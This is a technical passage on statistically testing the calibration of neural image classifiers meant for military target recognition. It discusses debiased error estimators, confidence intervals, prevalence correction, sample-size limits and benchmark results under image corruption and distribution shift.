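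Squaring the gaps instead of taking absolute values makes the bias removable. Let each case contribute the difference y − c, where y is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The square of the average difference is too large on average, because it includes each case's difference multiplied by itself, and that product is always positive. Products of two different cases have no such bias, since the luck of one case is independent of the luck of the other. The debiased estimate of the squared calibration error therefore uses only pairs of different cases:

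(1/N) × Σₘ [1 / (Nₘ − 1)] × Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yⱼ − cⱼ), summed over pairs i ≠ j in bin m

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. For the 100 detections used earlier, the plain squared error is 0.0070, the same as the calibration part of their Brier score, and the debiased squared error is 0.0009. The square roots of these errors are 0.08 and 0.03, so chance could account for much of the apparent miscalibration.

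Debiasing makes narrower bins practical. In experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that with 100 bins the debiased estimate was much closer to the true calibration error than the plain one. Someone who wanted a recalibrated model with a calibration error below 1.5 percent could use 100 bins with the debiased estimate but only 15 with the plain one. The 15-bin model's mean squared error was 13 percent higher than the 100-bin model's.

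The bias can reverse a comparison. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) constructs a miscalibrated classifier whose plain squared error is lower on average than that of a perfectly calibrated one. The miscalibrated classifier is underconfident, so the true probabilities lie further from 0.5 than the ones it reports. Outcomes with more extreme probabilities vary less, and in this example the reduced noise lowers the error by more than the squared gap between reported and true probabilities raises it. The debiased estimate doesn't have this fault.

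A single overall number can still miss miscalibration at high confidence. The 100 detections include nine errors at 0.95, where a calibrated classifier would average three and would make nine or more in only about one test in 350. Yet the debiased total of 0.0009 is unremarkable, because labels at 0.55 and 0.75 are much noisier than labels at 0.95 and dominate the sum. Sun and colleagues point out that the estimate is closely related to Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which divides each squared gap by the noise expected at that confidence. The statistic gives 12.6 for the detections at 0.95, 0.4 for those at 0.75 and 0.1 for those at 0.55. A calibrated classifier would exceed their sum in fewer than 1 percent of tests.

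### Consistency bars and confidence intervals

Testers can show the role of chance directly on a reliability diagram. They keep the reported confidences, let a computer draw a correct or wrong outcome for each label as if the classifier were calibrated, and record the share correct in each bin. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form a consistency bar. For the 100 detections the bars are wide:

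| Reported confidence | Detections | Share correct | Range expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0.85 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.80 |

Only the first row shows miscalibration. The other two are consistent with both miscalibration and perfect calibration, and the last would be consistent with almost any degree of miscalibration. Lee and colleagues recommend the same kind of simulation, called consistency resampling, to decide how large a calibration statistic must be to count as evidence of miscalibration.

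Their results on CIFAR-10 show why a raw ECE is not enough to judge calibration. They tested three networks on 10,000 photographs, before and after several kinds of recalibration. The tests rejected calibration for a ResNet-50 with an ECE of 0.62 percent, but not for a VGG-19 with a higher ECE of 1.13 percent.

A consistency bar is used to check whether the data fit the assumption that the classifier is calibrated. A confidence interval doesn't require that assumption. It gives the range of calibration errors consistent with the data, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. Many researchers compute the interval by bootstrapping. They draw cases at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, then recompute the error and repeat. If the test includes several images of each vehicle, they should draw vehicles instead of individual images and keep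 each vehicle's images together.

The bootstrap understates a buyer's uncertainty when a classifier makes no errors in testing. After 40 correct labels out of 40, every resampled set also contains 40 correct labels, so the bootstrap interval for the error rate runs from zero to zero, while the exact upper bound is 7.2 percent. In simulations, Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for calibration error also contain the true value less often than they should, especially when that error is small.

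This happens because the estimate's random fluctuations shrink at different rates for calibrated and miscalibrated models as the number of test cases grows. The square of an average of n measurements shows the same effect. Its fluctuations are proportional to 1/n if the true mean is zero and to 1/√n otherwise. Sun and colleagues derive a formula for each case and combine them into an interval that never goes below zero and includes zero only when the estimate is small enough. Their proof assumes that the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence and that the confidences cover the whole scale, with plenty of cases in every bin. A network that reports confidence above 0.9 for most of its labels fits the second assumption poorly.

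They write that if the interval includes zero, a model's provider can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that one may treat a classifier as calibrated until a test shows otherwise. For a weapon, this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since the easiest way to get an interval that includes zero is to test very few cases. The upper end of the interval is a better basis for a decision, because it falls only when the evidence is good.

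### Correcting for prevalence

More test cases do not reduce the error caused by a change in prevalence. In the earlier example, reports of "launcher, 0.95" fell from 95 to 50 percent correct when launchers went from half of all vehicles to one in twenty. If launchers were one in a hundred, about 16 percent of those reports would be correct.

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. The test collection had equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, so before the classifier saw an image the odds were 1 to 1, and its report multiplied them by 19. In the field the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 99, a probability of 19/118, or 0.16. In general, if launchers have prevalence π in the test and π′ in the field, the corrected confidence is

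p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

This correction assumes that only the proportions of launchers and other vehicles differ between the test collection and the field. Launchers must look the same in both, and so must the other vehicles taken as a group. If fuel trucks that resemble launchers make up a larger share of the other vehicles in the field, the multiplier of 19 is too high. The original 0.95 must also have been calibrated on the test collection. Finally, someone has to know the prevalence of launchers in the field, and an adversary who hides launchers is trying to prevent that. If the prevalence is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected confidence is 0.09, and if it is 2 percent, the corrected confidence is 0.28.

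The correction also shows how little evidence a balanced test may contain. In the test collection, 190 launchers and 10 trucks received the label "launcher, 0.95". At a prevalence of 1 in 100, each of those trucks represents 99 times as many vehicles as each launcher, so the result depends almost entirely on the count of 10 trucks. That count is compatible with a true average between about 5 and 18, so the corrected share of these labels that are right could be anywhere from 9 to 29 percent. Adding launchers would barely narrow that range, so the testers need more trucks, especially ones that might fool the classifier.

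By the same formula, a label that must be right 95 percent of the time at a prevalence of 1 in 100 needs a confidence of about 0.9995 on the balanced collection. Confirming that reports at that confidence are correct about 99.95 percent of the time takes roughly 5,600 of them without an error.

### Limits on every test

So far the testers have chosen a label and a confidence in advance. Testing claims about the whole range of confidence is harder, and statisticians have worked out by how much. Here δ is the size of the calibration error that the test should detect.

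Lee and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no number of test cases is enough to verify calibration when a classifier's confidence varies continuously. A classifier could be right more often than its confidence implies in one very narrow band of confidence, less often in the next, and so on across the scale. If the bands are so narrow that hardly any two test cases share one, the correct and wrong labels look just as they would from a calibrated classifier. For any finite test, the bands could be narrow enough for the miscalibration to go undetected.

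Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the gap between share correct and confidence changes smoothly. In the simplest version, the gap changes by at most a constant L times the change in confidence. Their test, T-Cal, computes the debiased squared error and compares it with what a calibrated classifier would produce. They prove that the test works by calculating this statistic's average and variance for calibrated and miscalibrated classifiers, and showing that the two averages are many standard deviations apart once δ is large enough. They prove that no test can do much better by building alternating patterns like the one above, as narrow as the smoothness assumption allows, and showing that the resulting data are nearly indistinguishable from calibrated data.

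For a single confidence under the simplest smoothness condition, the required number of cases grows as 1/δ^2.5. The best number of bins grows as n^(2/5), where n is the number of cases. If the constant factor were 1, that would be about 40 bins for 10,000 cases. Since nobody knows in advance how smooth the curve is, a practical version of the test tries 2, 4, 8 and more bins, which requires slightly more cases. If the test rejects calibration, that result is trustworthy even if the smoothness assumption is false. But the test's power to detect miscalibration depends on that assumption and on the confidences being spread fairly evenly over the scale.

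Fewer test cases are needed if miscalibration is measured instead by the distance to calibration, the amount by which confidences would have to change to become calibrated. Hu and colleagues showed that about 1/δ² cases are enough to distinguish a perfectly calibrated classifier from one at distance δ, and that no method can do so with substantially fewer. Their test is correct at least two times in three, and repeating it on fresh data and taking the majority result makes it more reliable. They also proved that tests based on binned ECE need about 1/δ^2.5 cases.

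The alternating bands explain these differences. If the gap reaches δ in each band and can change only at rate L, each band must be about δ/L wide, so the scale has room for about L/δ of them. Measuring the gap in one band to within δ takes about 1/δ² cases, so measuring it in every band takes about L/δ³. Estimating ECE takes this many cases, since it adds up the size of the gap in each band, whatever its sign. Detecting that some pattern exists takes fewer, about √L/δ^2.5, because the test can pool weak evidence from all the bands, which reduces the factor L/δ to its square root. The pattern adds little to the distance to calibration, since moving a few cases into the neighbouring band would repair it. Only broad errors make this distance large, and those are visible in averages over many cases.

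| Task | Growth in cases needed | Effect of halving δ |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct for one label at one confidence | 1/δ² | 4 times as many |
| Detecting a distance to calibration of δ | 1/δ² | 4 times as many |
| Detecting an ECE of δ | 1/δ^2.5 | 6 times as many |
| Estimating ECE to within δ | about 1/δ³ | 8 times as many |
| Detecting an error of δ in full calibration over ten classes | 1/δ^6.5 | 90 times as many |

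So although testing distance to calibration requires fewer test cases than testing ECE, it can miss an error close to an engagement threshold, as already noted for smooth measures.

The last row of the table comes from T-Cal's general formula for full multiclass calibration. Gopalan and colleagues used the birthday paradox to prove the exponential sample requirement mentioned earlier. Their proof uses a large collection of very different lists of softmax values and compares two worlds. In one, the true class is drawn at random with the listed probabilities each time a list appears, so the classifier is calibrated. In the other, each list's true class is drawn once and then fixed. The two worlds look identical until some list appears twice. With a million lists, that takes about 1,200 test cases, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of classes. Checking each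 reported label separately avoids this exponential growth.

Developers can need more cases to build a classifier if they promise calibration in many overlapping groups, such as every combination of terrain, season and viewing angle. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), learning a predictor with an error of at most δ in every group takes about 1/δ² cases when the number of groups is fixed, and about 1/δ³ when it grows as δ shrinks. The proof constructs groups such that any predictor calibrated in all of them must come close to the true probability for every input. These figures are for building a predictor, so testing a finished one on a short list of groups can take fewer cases.

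### Are accurate classifiers harder to audit?

Wang adds the classifier's error rate, written ε, to these results. For m labelled cases, Wang gives the smallest achievable error in estimating ECE, up to a constant factor, as

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

With L = 1, an error rate of 5 percent and 10,000 cases, this is 0.017. Wang concludes that "better models are harder to audit."

For a fixed precision, the formula requires fewer test cases as the error rate ε falls. In Wang's calculation, estimating ECE to within 0.01 takes 100,000 cases at an error rate of 10 percent and 10,000 at 1 percent. The conclusion that better classifiers need more test cases follows only if the required precision tightens along with the error rate. If testers want to know ECE to within ε, the requirement becomes L/ε², which grows as the classifier improves.

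A simpler test illustrates both readings. Suppose testers check one label at one confidence, accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and want an 80 percent chance of catching a given rise in the error rate:

| Error rate if calibrated | Error rate to catch | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | roughly 160 |
| 1% | 6% | roughly 70 |
| 1% | 2% | roughly 850 |

A rise of five percentage points in the error rate is easier to detect in the more accurate classifier, but a doubling is harder to detect. For a weapon, the doubling may well be what matters, because it means twice as many attacks on wrong objects, so Wang's conclusion is reasonable for high engagement thresholds. However, the conclusion depends on which change the buyer wants to detect and doesn't hold for accurate models in general.

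The proof of the upper bound is standard and sound. Dividing the scale into B bins adds an error of at most L/B by blurring the curve, chance adds about √(εB/m), and the best B makes the two equal. The argument for the lower bound, which is meant to show that no estimator can do better, has gaps. In the main proof, Wang places N small bumps on the calibration curve and analyzes how well data can distinguish two ways of choosing their heights at random. The printed steps give only √(ε/m), a much weaker limit, because N cancels. A second proof uses patterns that all have the same ECE, so an estimator could get the ECE right without telling them apart. Another appendix describes a test that reaches precision δ after about ε/δ² ordinary cases, which would contradict the paper's own lower bound.

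A third, better-supported derivation treats the calibration gap as a curve observed through random noise and uses a 1999 theorem by Lepski, Nemirovski and Spokoiny on estimating the average absolute value of such a curve. This supports the power of one third, apart from logarithmic factors, for large m and confidences concentrated near 1 − ε. Wang conjectures that the logarithmic factors disappear. But Han, Jiao and Mukherjee (2017), in *On Estimation of Lᵣ-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models*, had already shown that an estimator in this noise model can achieve a slightly smaller error, proportional to (n ln n)^(−1/3), for curves as smooth as Wang's, where n corresponds to m/ε. They also proved that no estimator can improve on this rate over a slightly larger class of curves.

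ECE is harder to estimate than a squared error because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, and noise near that corner biases the estimated gap upward. A squared gap can be estimated without bias from pairs of cases. Han and colleagues use the observed absolute value where the gap is clearly away from zero. Near zero, they replace the absolute value with a polynomial whose terms they can estimate without bias.

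The rate (Lε/m)^(1/3) describes the worst curve allowed by the assumptions, and its constant is unknown, so it is not a noise floor for a particular test. Wang nevertheless uses it as one to argue that many published benchmark gains are too small to verify. Simulating a calibrated classifier with the confidences reported in the test gives a more relevant estimate of that floor.

### What choosing the cases can save

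Testers can run the classifier on a large unlabelled collection, which takes little work, and then concentrate their labelling on the confidence levels they most need to check. If 5 percent of detections have a confidence above 0.95, a random sample needs about 6,000 labels to include 299 of them, while a targeted sample needs only 299. The selection may depend on the images and the reported confidences. If it also depends on which detections have turned out to be wrong, the testers must reweight the results, or the estimated share of correct detections will be biased.

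Wang claims a larger gain for adaptive selection, in which the tester uses early results to choose later cases. The error in estimating ECE would fall to about √(ε/m) and would no longer depend on L. Ignoring constants, measuring ECE to within 0.02 at an error rate of 5 percent and L = 1 would take 125 cases instead of 6,250. In an experiment with three language models answering multiple-choice questions, the estimates converged faster with adaptive selection, and 2,000 queries brought the error below 0.01 for each model.

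However, one step of the proof is unjustified. The proof first uses half the queries to find where the gap is positive and where it is negative, then assumes that the remaining zone, where the gap is too close to zero to tell, must be narrow because the curve is smooth. Smoothness only limits how fast the gap can change, so the gap of a well-calibrated classifier could stay near zero over the whole scale. The claimed rate may still be right, but this argument does not establish it.

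For military tests, the saving also depends on where the labels come from. An analyst may need hours to identify an object in an archived satellite image, so labelling fewer images saves a lot of time. In a field trial, the testers place the vehicles themselves and already know every label. They spend their money on finding and moving the vehicles and flying the sensor. A rule for selecting which images to label doesn't reduce those expenses, and it can't supply images of a launcher that was never photographed.

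Narrowing the claim reduces the number of test cases needed more reliably than adaptive selection does. For example, the claim can be limited to the tail gap, which is the average of confidence minus correctness over cases with confidence above a threshold. Calculating the tail gap requires no absolute values or bins, and the precision of the estimate does not depend on how smooth the calibration curve is. If confidence in these cases is about 0.95, about 460 independent cases above the threshold are enough to estimate the gap to within 2 percentage points.

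## Benchmark experiments: overconfidence and changed conditions

Most experiments on calibration use public collections of labelled photographs, mainly of animals, household objects and ordinary vehicles. These collections are large, and researchers can blur, darken or replace the images to see how a network's confidence changes.

The experiments that drew wide attention to overconfidence date from 2017. Guo and colleagues trained networks of that time on six collections of photographs and measured ECE with 15 bins. They then applied temperature scaling, a form of recalibration with a single adjustable number. Some of their results were:

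| Photographs | Network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Birds (200 species) | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.4% | 0.2% |

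The 110-layer ResNet was more accurate on CIFAR-100 than LeNet, a design from the 1990s, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. The house-number images are an exception because the network mislabelled only 2 percent of them, which left little room for overconfidence.

Guo and colleagues also varied one feature of the networks at a time. ECE grew as they added layers or widened them. It was also higher with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim to prove that these features cause overconfidence.

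### How training inflates confidence

The likely cause, as described earlier, is that larger logits keep lowering the training loss even after the network's labels are correct. If a two-class network gives a training image a logit of 2 for the true class and 0 for the other, its confidence is 0.88. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.98 and cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02 without improving accuracy.

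Now suppose the same network is right about 88 percent of the time on new images. With logits of (2, 0) it is calibrated, and its average loss on those images is 0.37. With logits of (4, 0) it is overconfident by 10 percentage points, and its average loss is 0.50, because each wrong label adds much more to the loss. Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in a 110-layer ResNet. Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have kept training.

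Temperature scaling reverses the inflation without changing accuracy by dividing every logit by the same number T before applying softmax. In the example, T = 2 turns (4, 0) back into (2, 0). Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images held back from training.

More flexible corrections can do worse when labels are scarce. Matrix scaling, for example, has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 images, it raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 25.5 percent. However, a single T softens or sharpens all labels together, so it cannot fix a classifier that is badly overconfident about launchers but nearly calibrated on trucks.

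The link between depth and overconfidence still appears in recent work. In *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Schulze, Ebert and colleagues trained ResNets of four depths on CIFAR-100. The 101-layer network was more accurate than the 18-layer one (78 versus 75 percent), but its ECE was twice as high (8.8 versus 4.4 percent).

### Increasing corruption

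All of those test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) took ResNets trained on clean photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, including blur and noise, each at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both deteriorated as the corruption increased.

The comparison covered several ways of improving confidence. An ensemble averages the softmax values of separately trained networks, in this case ten. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages the results of many such runs. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the corrupted test sets:

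| Method | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, still helped on average, but the ECE was 0.18 or more on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. It worsened calibration on records of clicks on online advertisements, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Ensembles performed best on the image sets, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original at medium and high corruption, so the ensemble's advantage does not seem to come from its size alone.

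### Why recalibration on clean images can fail

A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on those images. Fog or blur changes both quantities, and usually by different amounts. The clean images contain no information about the new gap. Two invented networks with two classes illustrate what can happen:

| | Share correct | Original confidence | Confidence after recalibration on clean images |
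|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, clean | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Network A, fog | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Network B, clean | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Network B, fog | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Network A is overconfident on clean images, so the developer fits a temperature of 2. Fog lowers its accuracy much more than its logits. Recalibration shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy in fog only from 0.35 to 0.22, and closing the gap completely would take a temperature of about 7. Network B is underconfident on clean images, so recalibration raises its confidence. In fog its original confidence happens to be almost right, and recalibration makes it 0.09 too high.

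Labelled images from the new conditions would solve the problem, but a military developer may have none from the next theatre of operations. Some researchers therefore try to make training more robust. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) filters out fine detail from training images, on the theory that shifts mostly alter such detail. Without data from the new conditions, the method cut a version of calibration error by 40 percent on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. This is a useful gain, though most of the error remained. Fine detail may also distinguish one vehicle type from another, so the method would need testing on military images.

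### Objects outside the training data

A corrupted photograph of a dog still shows something on the network's list of classes, but a military classifier will also encounter objects that are not on its list, such as the combine harvester mentioned earlier. Any label it gives such an object is wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that high confidence is unavoidable for some inputs far from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values.

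The proof multiplies all of an image's pixel values by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the image eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to α, and softmax drives the confidence towards 1. This holds for almost every starting image, provided no two logits depend on the pixels in exactly the same way. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit after division by T.

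Pixel values in ordinary photographs have a fixed maximum, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. It would be more relevant to a sensor that feeds a network signals with no upper limit on their strength, which is one reason to cap or rescale the inputs.

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real images. They trained two ResNets on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one that was also trained to give all ten classes equal probability on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 0.10.

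| Images shown | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The extra training did not reduce accuracy, and it worked very well on noise and house numbers. It did not help with images of classrooms or with the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data. A civilian vehicle that resembles a launcher is more like those images than like noise.

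Ensembles reduce this problem but do not remove it. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. An ensemble performed best, but fewer than 65 percent of the labels it gave with confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

### Newer networks

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) examined whether the earlier findings still held for newer network designs. They compared 180 models from 16 families. Two families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, process an image as a set of patches, without convolutions, the small sliding filters used in ResNets. Both were highly accurate and among the best calibrated, before and after temperature scaling, and their calibration worsened more slowly as corruption increased.

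The study also used natural shifts, in which the images are new instead of artificially damaged. ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The models that best combined accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet generally did so on the shifted sets too. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under shift.

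More training data did not explain the differences. Within one ResNet-based family, the same design had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether it was first trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the architecture was responsible. They also warned that, in that family, whether ECE rose or fell with accuracy depended on the number of bins.

Minderer and colleagues, who compared families of networks, hoped that good calibration on clean data would generally carry over to unexpected conditions. Ovadia and colleagues had concluded that it usually does not, but they compared methods applied to the same kind of network.

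In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found them underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2 percent compared with 81.8 percent) but had a higher ECE (0.094 compared with 0.038). Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. As in the Network B example, shift raised every model's confidence relative to its accuracy, which brought the underconfident newer models closer to calibration. Recalibration on clean images removed the underconfidence that had offset this effect. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

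A buyer cannot count on a newer network to solve the problem. Hekler and colleagues adapted similar models to four medical collections, ranging from 780 ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. On these collections the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues had found on ImageNet. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted images of skin lesions, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to extensive training on similar images, which would also explain why it disappeared on the skin-lesion images. A military classifier is more likely to resemble the medical ones, as a general network adapted to a small, specialised and unbalanced collection.

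### When ensembles are underconfident

Averaging several networks lowers confidence, which helps if the networks are overconfident. If they are already calibrated, it goes too far. Suppose three networks choose between two classes, each reports a confidence of 0.8, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent:

| | Share of cases | Ensemble's confidence | Share correct |
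|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Every member is calibrated, but the ensemble is underconfident by about 20 percentage points. Real networks tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. But the ensemble must be underconfident whenever it is more accurate than its members and their average confidence equals their accuracy, because the average confidence in the ensemble's label cannot exceed the members' average confidence in their own labels.

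Wen, Jerfel and colleagues reported this effect in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (2020). Data augmentation trains networks on altered or blended images. Some kinds lower confidence, and ensembling lowers it further. The results of Ovadia and colleagues may show the same effect. On the least affected quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the ensemble's ECE was up to 0.031, compared with 0.022 for temperature scaling, although ECE alone doesn't show whether the ensemble was overconfident or underconfident.

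Underconfidence is the safer error for a weapon that fires above a confidence threshold, but it also causes problems. An ensemble that reports 0.80 when it is right 98 percent of the time will never reach an engagement threshold of 0.95, and operators may respond by lowering the threshold. If the members then become overconfident in bad weather, many more errors will pass the lower threshold.

Some ensembles reduce computation by sharing most of their parts, and how much they share affects their calibration. Schulze and colleagues attached five separately trained final layers to one ResNet. The five were so alike that averaging them lowered the 101-layer network's ECE only from about 8.7 to 8.4 percent. Combining them through an extra trained layer lowered it to 2.8 percent, with slightly lower accuracy. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation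 Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, instead vary the strength of the signals throughout a large pretrained network, which adds less than 1 percent to its size. They report better calibration at similar accuracy. They also describe large pretrained models as often overconfident, unlike the underconfident ones on ImageNet, so testers should check whether a model is overconfident or underconfident before choosing a remedy.

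### Models that match images with text

A vision-language model such as CLIP is trained to match images with written descriptions. A user can add a class by typing its name, which could be attractive when a new type of vehicle appears and nobody has labelled images of it.

The model scores each description by its similarity to the image, and its confidence depends heavily on how the software scales those scores. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "missile launcher" and 0.20 to "truck". Softmax gives a confidence of 0.52. Multiplying the similarities by 20 first gives 0.88, and multiplying by 40 gives 0.98. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) finds that the raw similarities of CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, produce nearly equal values for all classes, which makes the confidences far too low. It sets the scale by matching an ordinary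 classifier's confidences on the new, unlabelled images. That classifier tends to become somewhat overconfident under shift, so some of its error may carry over.

With its standard scale, CLIP can be fairly well calibrated on everyday subjects. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP without further training had an average ECE of 4.4 percent over ten datasets. The highest, 9.1 percent, was on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land cover.

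Developers often adjust such models by tuning the text prompts, sometimes on the same images the model is about to classify. This can damage calibration, and several recent methods try to limit the damage. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) achieved an average ECE of 4.1 percent over 11 collections with one version of CLIP, compared with 5.8 percent for an earlier method designed for the same purpose. It also had a lower ECE than its competitors on three of four natural shifts of ImageNet. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested five methods that adapt CLIP during use. For all five, ECE under natural shift was lowest after a correction that moved the model's average uncertainty back towards its level before adaptation, which suggests that adaptation had made the model overconfident. Adaptation during use also complicates acceptance testing, because the model in the field is no longer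 the one the testers examined.

### Satellite and aerial images

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these benchmarks to military surveillance. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier to use. Some had been trained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a simple classifier on its output for four collections of overhead images, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels.

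On clean images the two kinds of encoder were almost equal, with accuracy of about 84 percent and ECE between 0.03 and 0.04. Average accuracy then fell as follows:

| | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |

Confidence fell far less than accuracy. At the highest level of cloud, which covers the whole image, ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and almost every model was overconfident. Nobody should expect correct labels for these images, but a useful classifier would report low confidence. A rule that sent low-confidence images to a human analyst would have sent almost none of them.

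Encoders trained on overhead images did worse under shift than those trained on ordinary photographs. On the two collections where all encoders received the same colour channels, the overhead-trained encoders had an average ECE of 0.44 at level 3 cloud, compared with 0.25 for the others. Lehmann and colleagues found that the outputs of the overhead-trained encoders changed less when the image deteriorated, which may have kept confidence high while accuracy fell sharply. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational.

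The results also cast doubt on whether tests on clean images identify the best model. The agreement between the encoders' calibration rankings on clean images and at level 3 cloud was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 16 encoders, but agreement declined with severity for all three kinds of damage.

None of the remedies they tried was enough. Neither temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, nor ensembles of five simple classifiers offset the decline. A Gaussian-process classifier, which directly represents its uncertainty about the decision rule, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on satellite-image models and found no calibration measurement in any of them, so few developers of such models would have noticed the problem.

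### Applying the results to a military sensor

Benchmarks are good at refuting general claims. The experiments contain counterexamples to two claims a developer might make, that a modern network needs no calibration test and that a low ECE on clean images guarantees a low ECE in fog. They also support the fairly general claim that corruption causes the loss of calibration, because the researchers change only the corruption and keep the labels the same.

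Benchmark experiments cannot establish the calibration error of a particular military classifier. The same network design can be underconfident on ImageNet and become less well calibrated when medical images are corrupted, and a change in the sensor, the classes or how common each class is could matter as much. Radar images differ even more from photographs, so calibration on them must be tested separately.

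Even a large benchmark contains little evidence about any one label. Guo and colleagues tested on 25,000 ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, about 25 per class. If all 25 labels for one class were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 11 percent. Corrupting the same photographs in 80 ways does not produce 80 times as many independent cases. Most of these studies also report ECE only for all labels and confidences together.

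The corruption levels do not correspond to fixed operating conditions for a military sensor either. In the satellite experiments, level 3 motion blur smears an image over nine pixels. Whether a drone's camera produces that much blur depends on its speed, altitude, exposure time and stabilisation. An opponent can also choose conditions that no standard list of corruptions includes.

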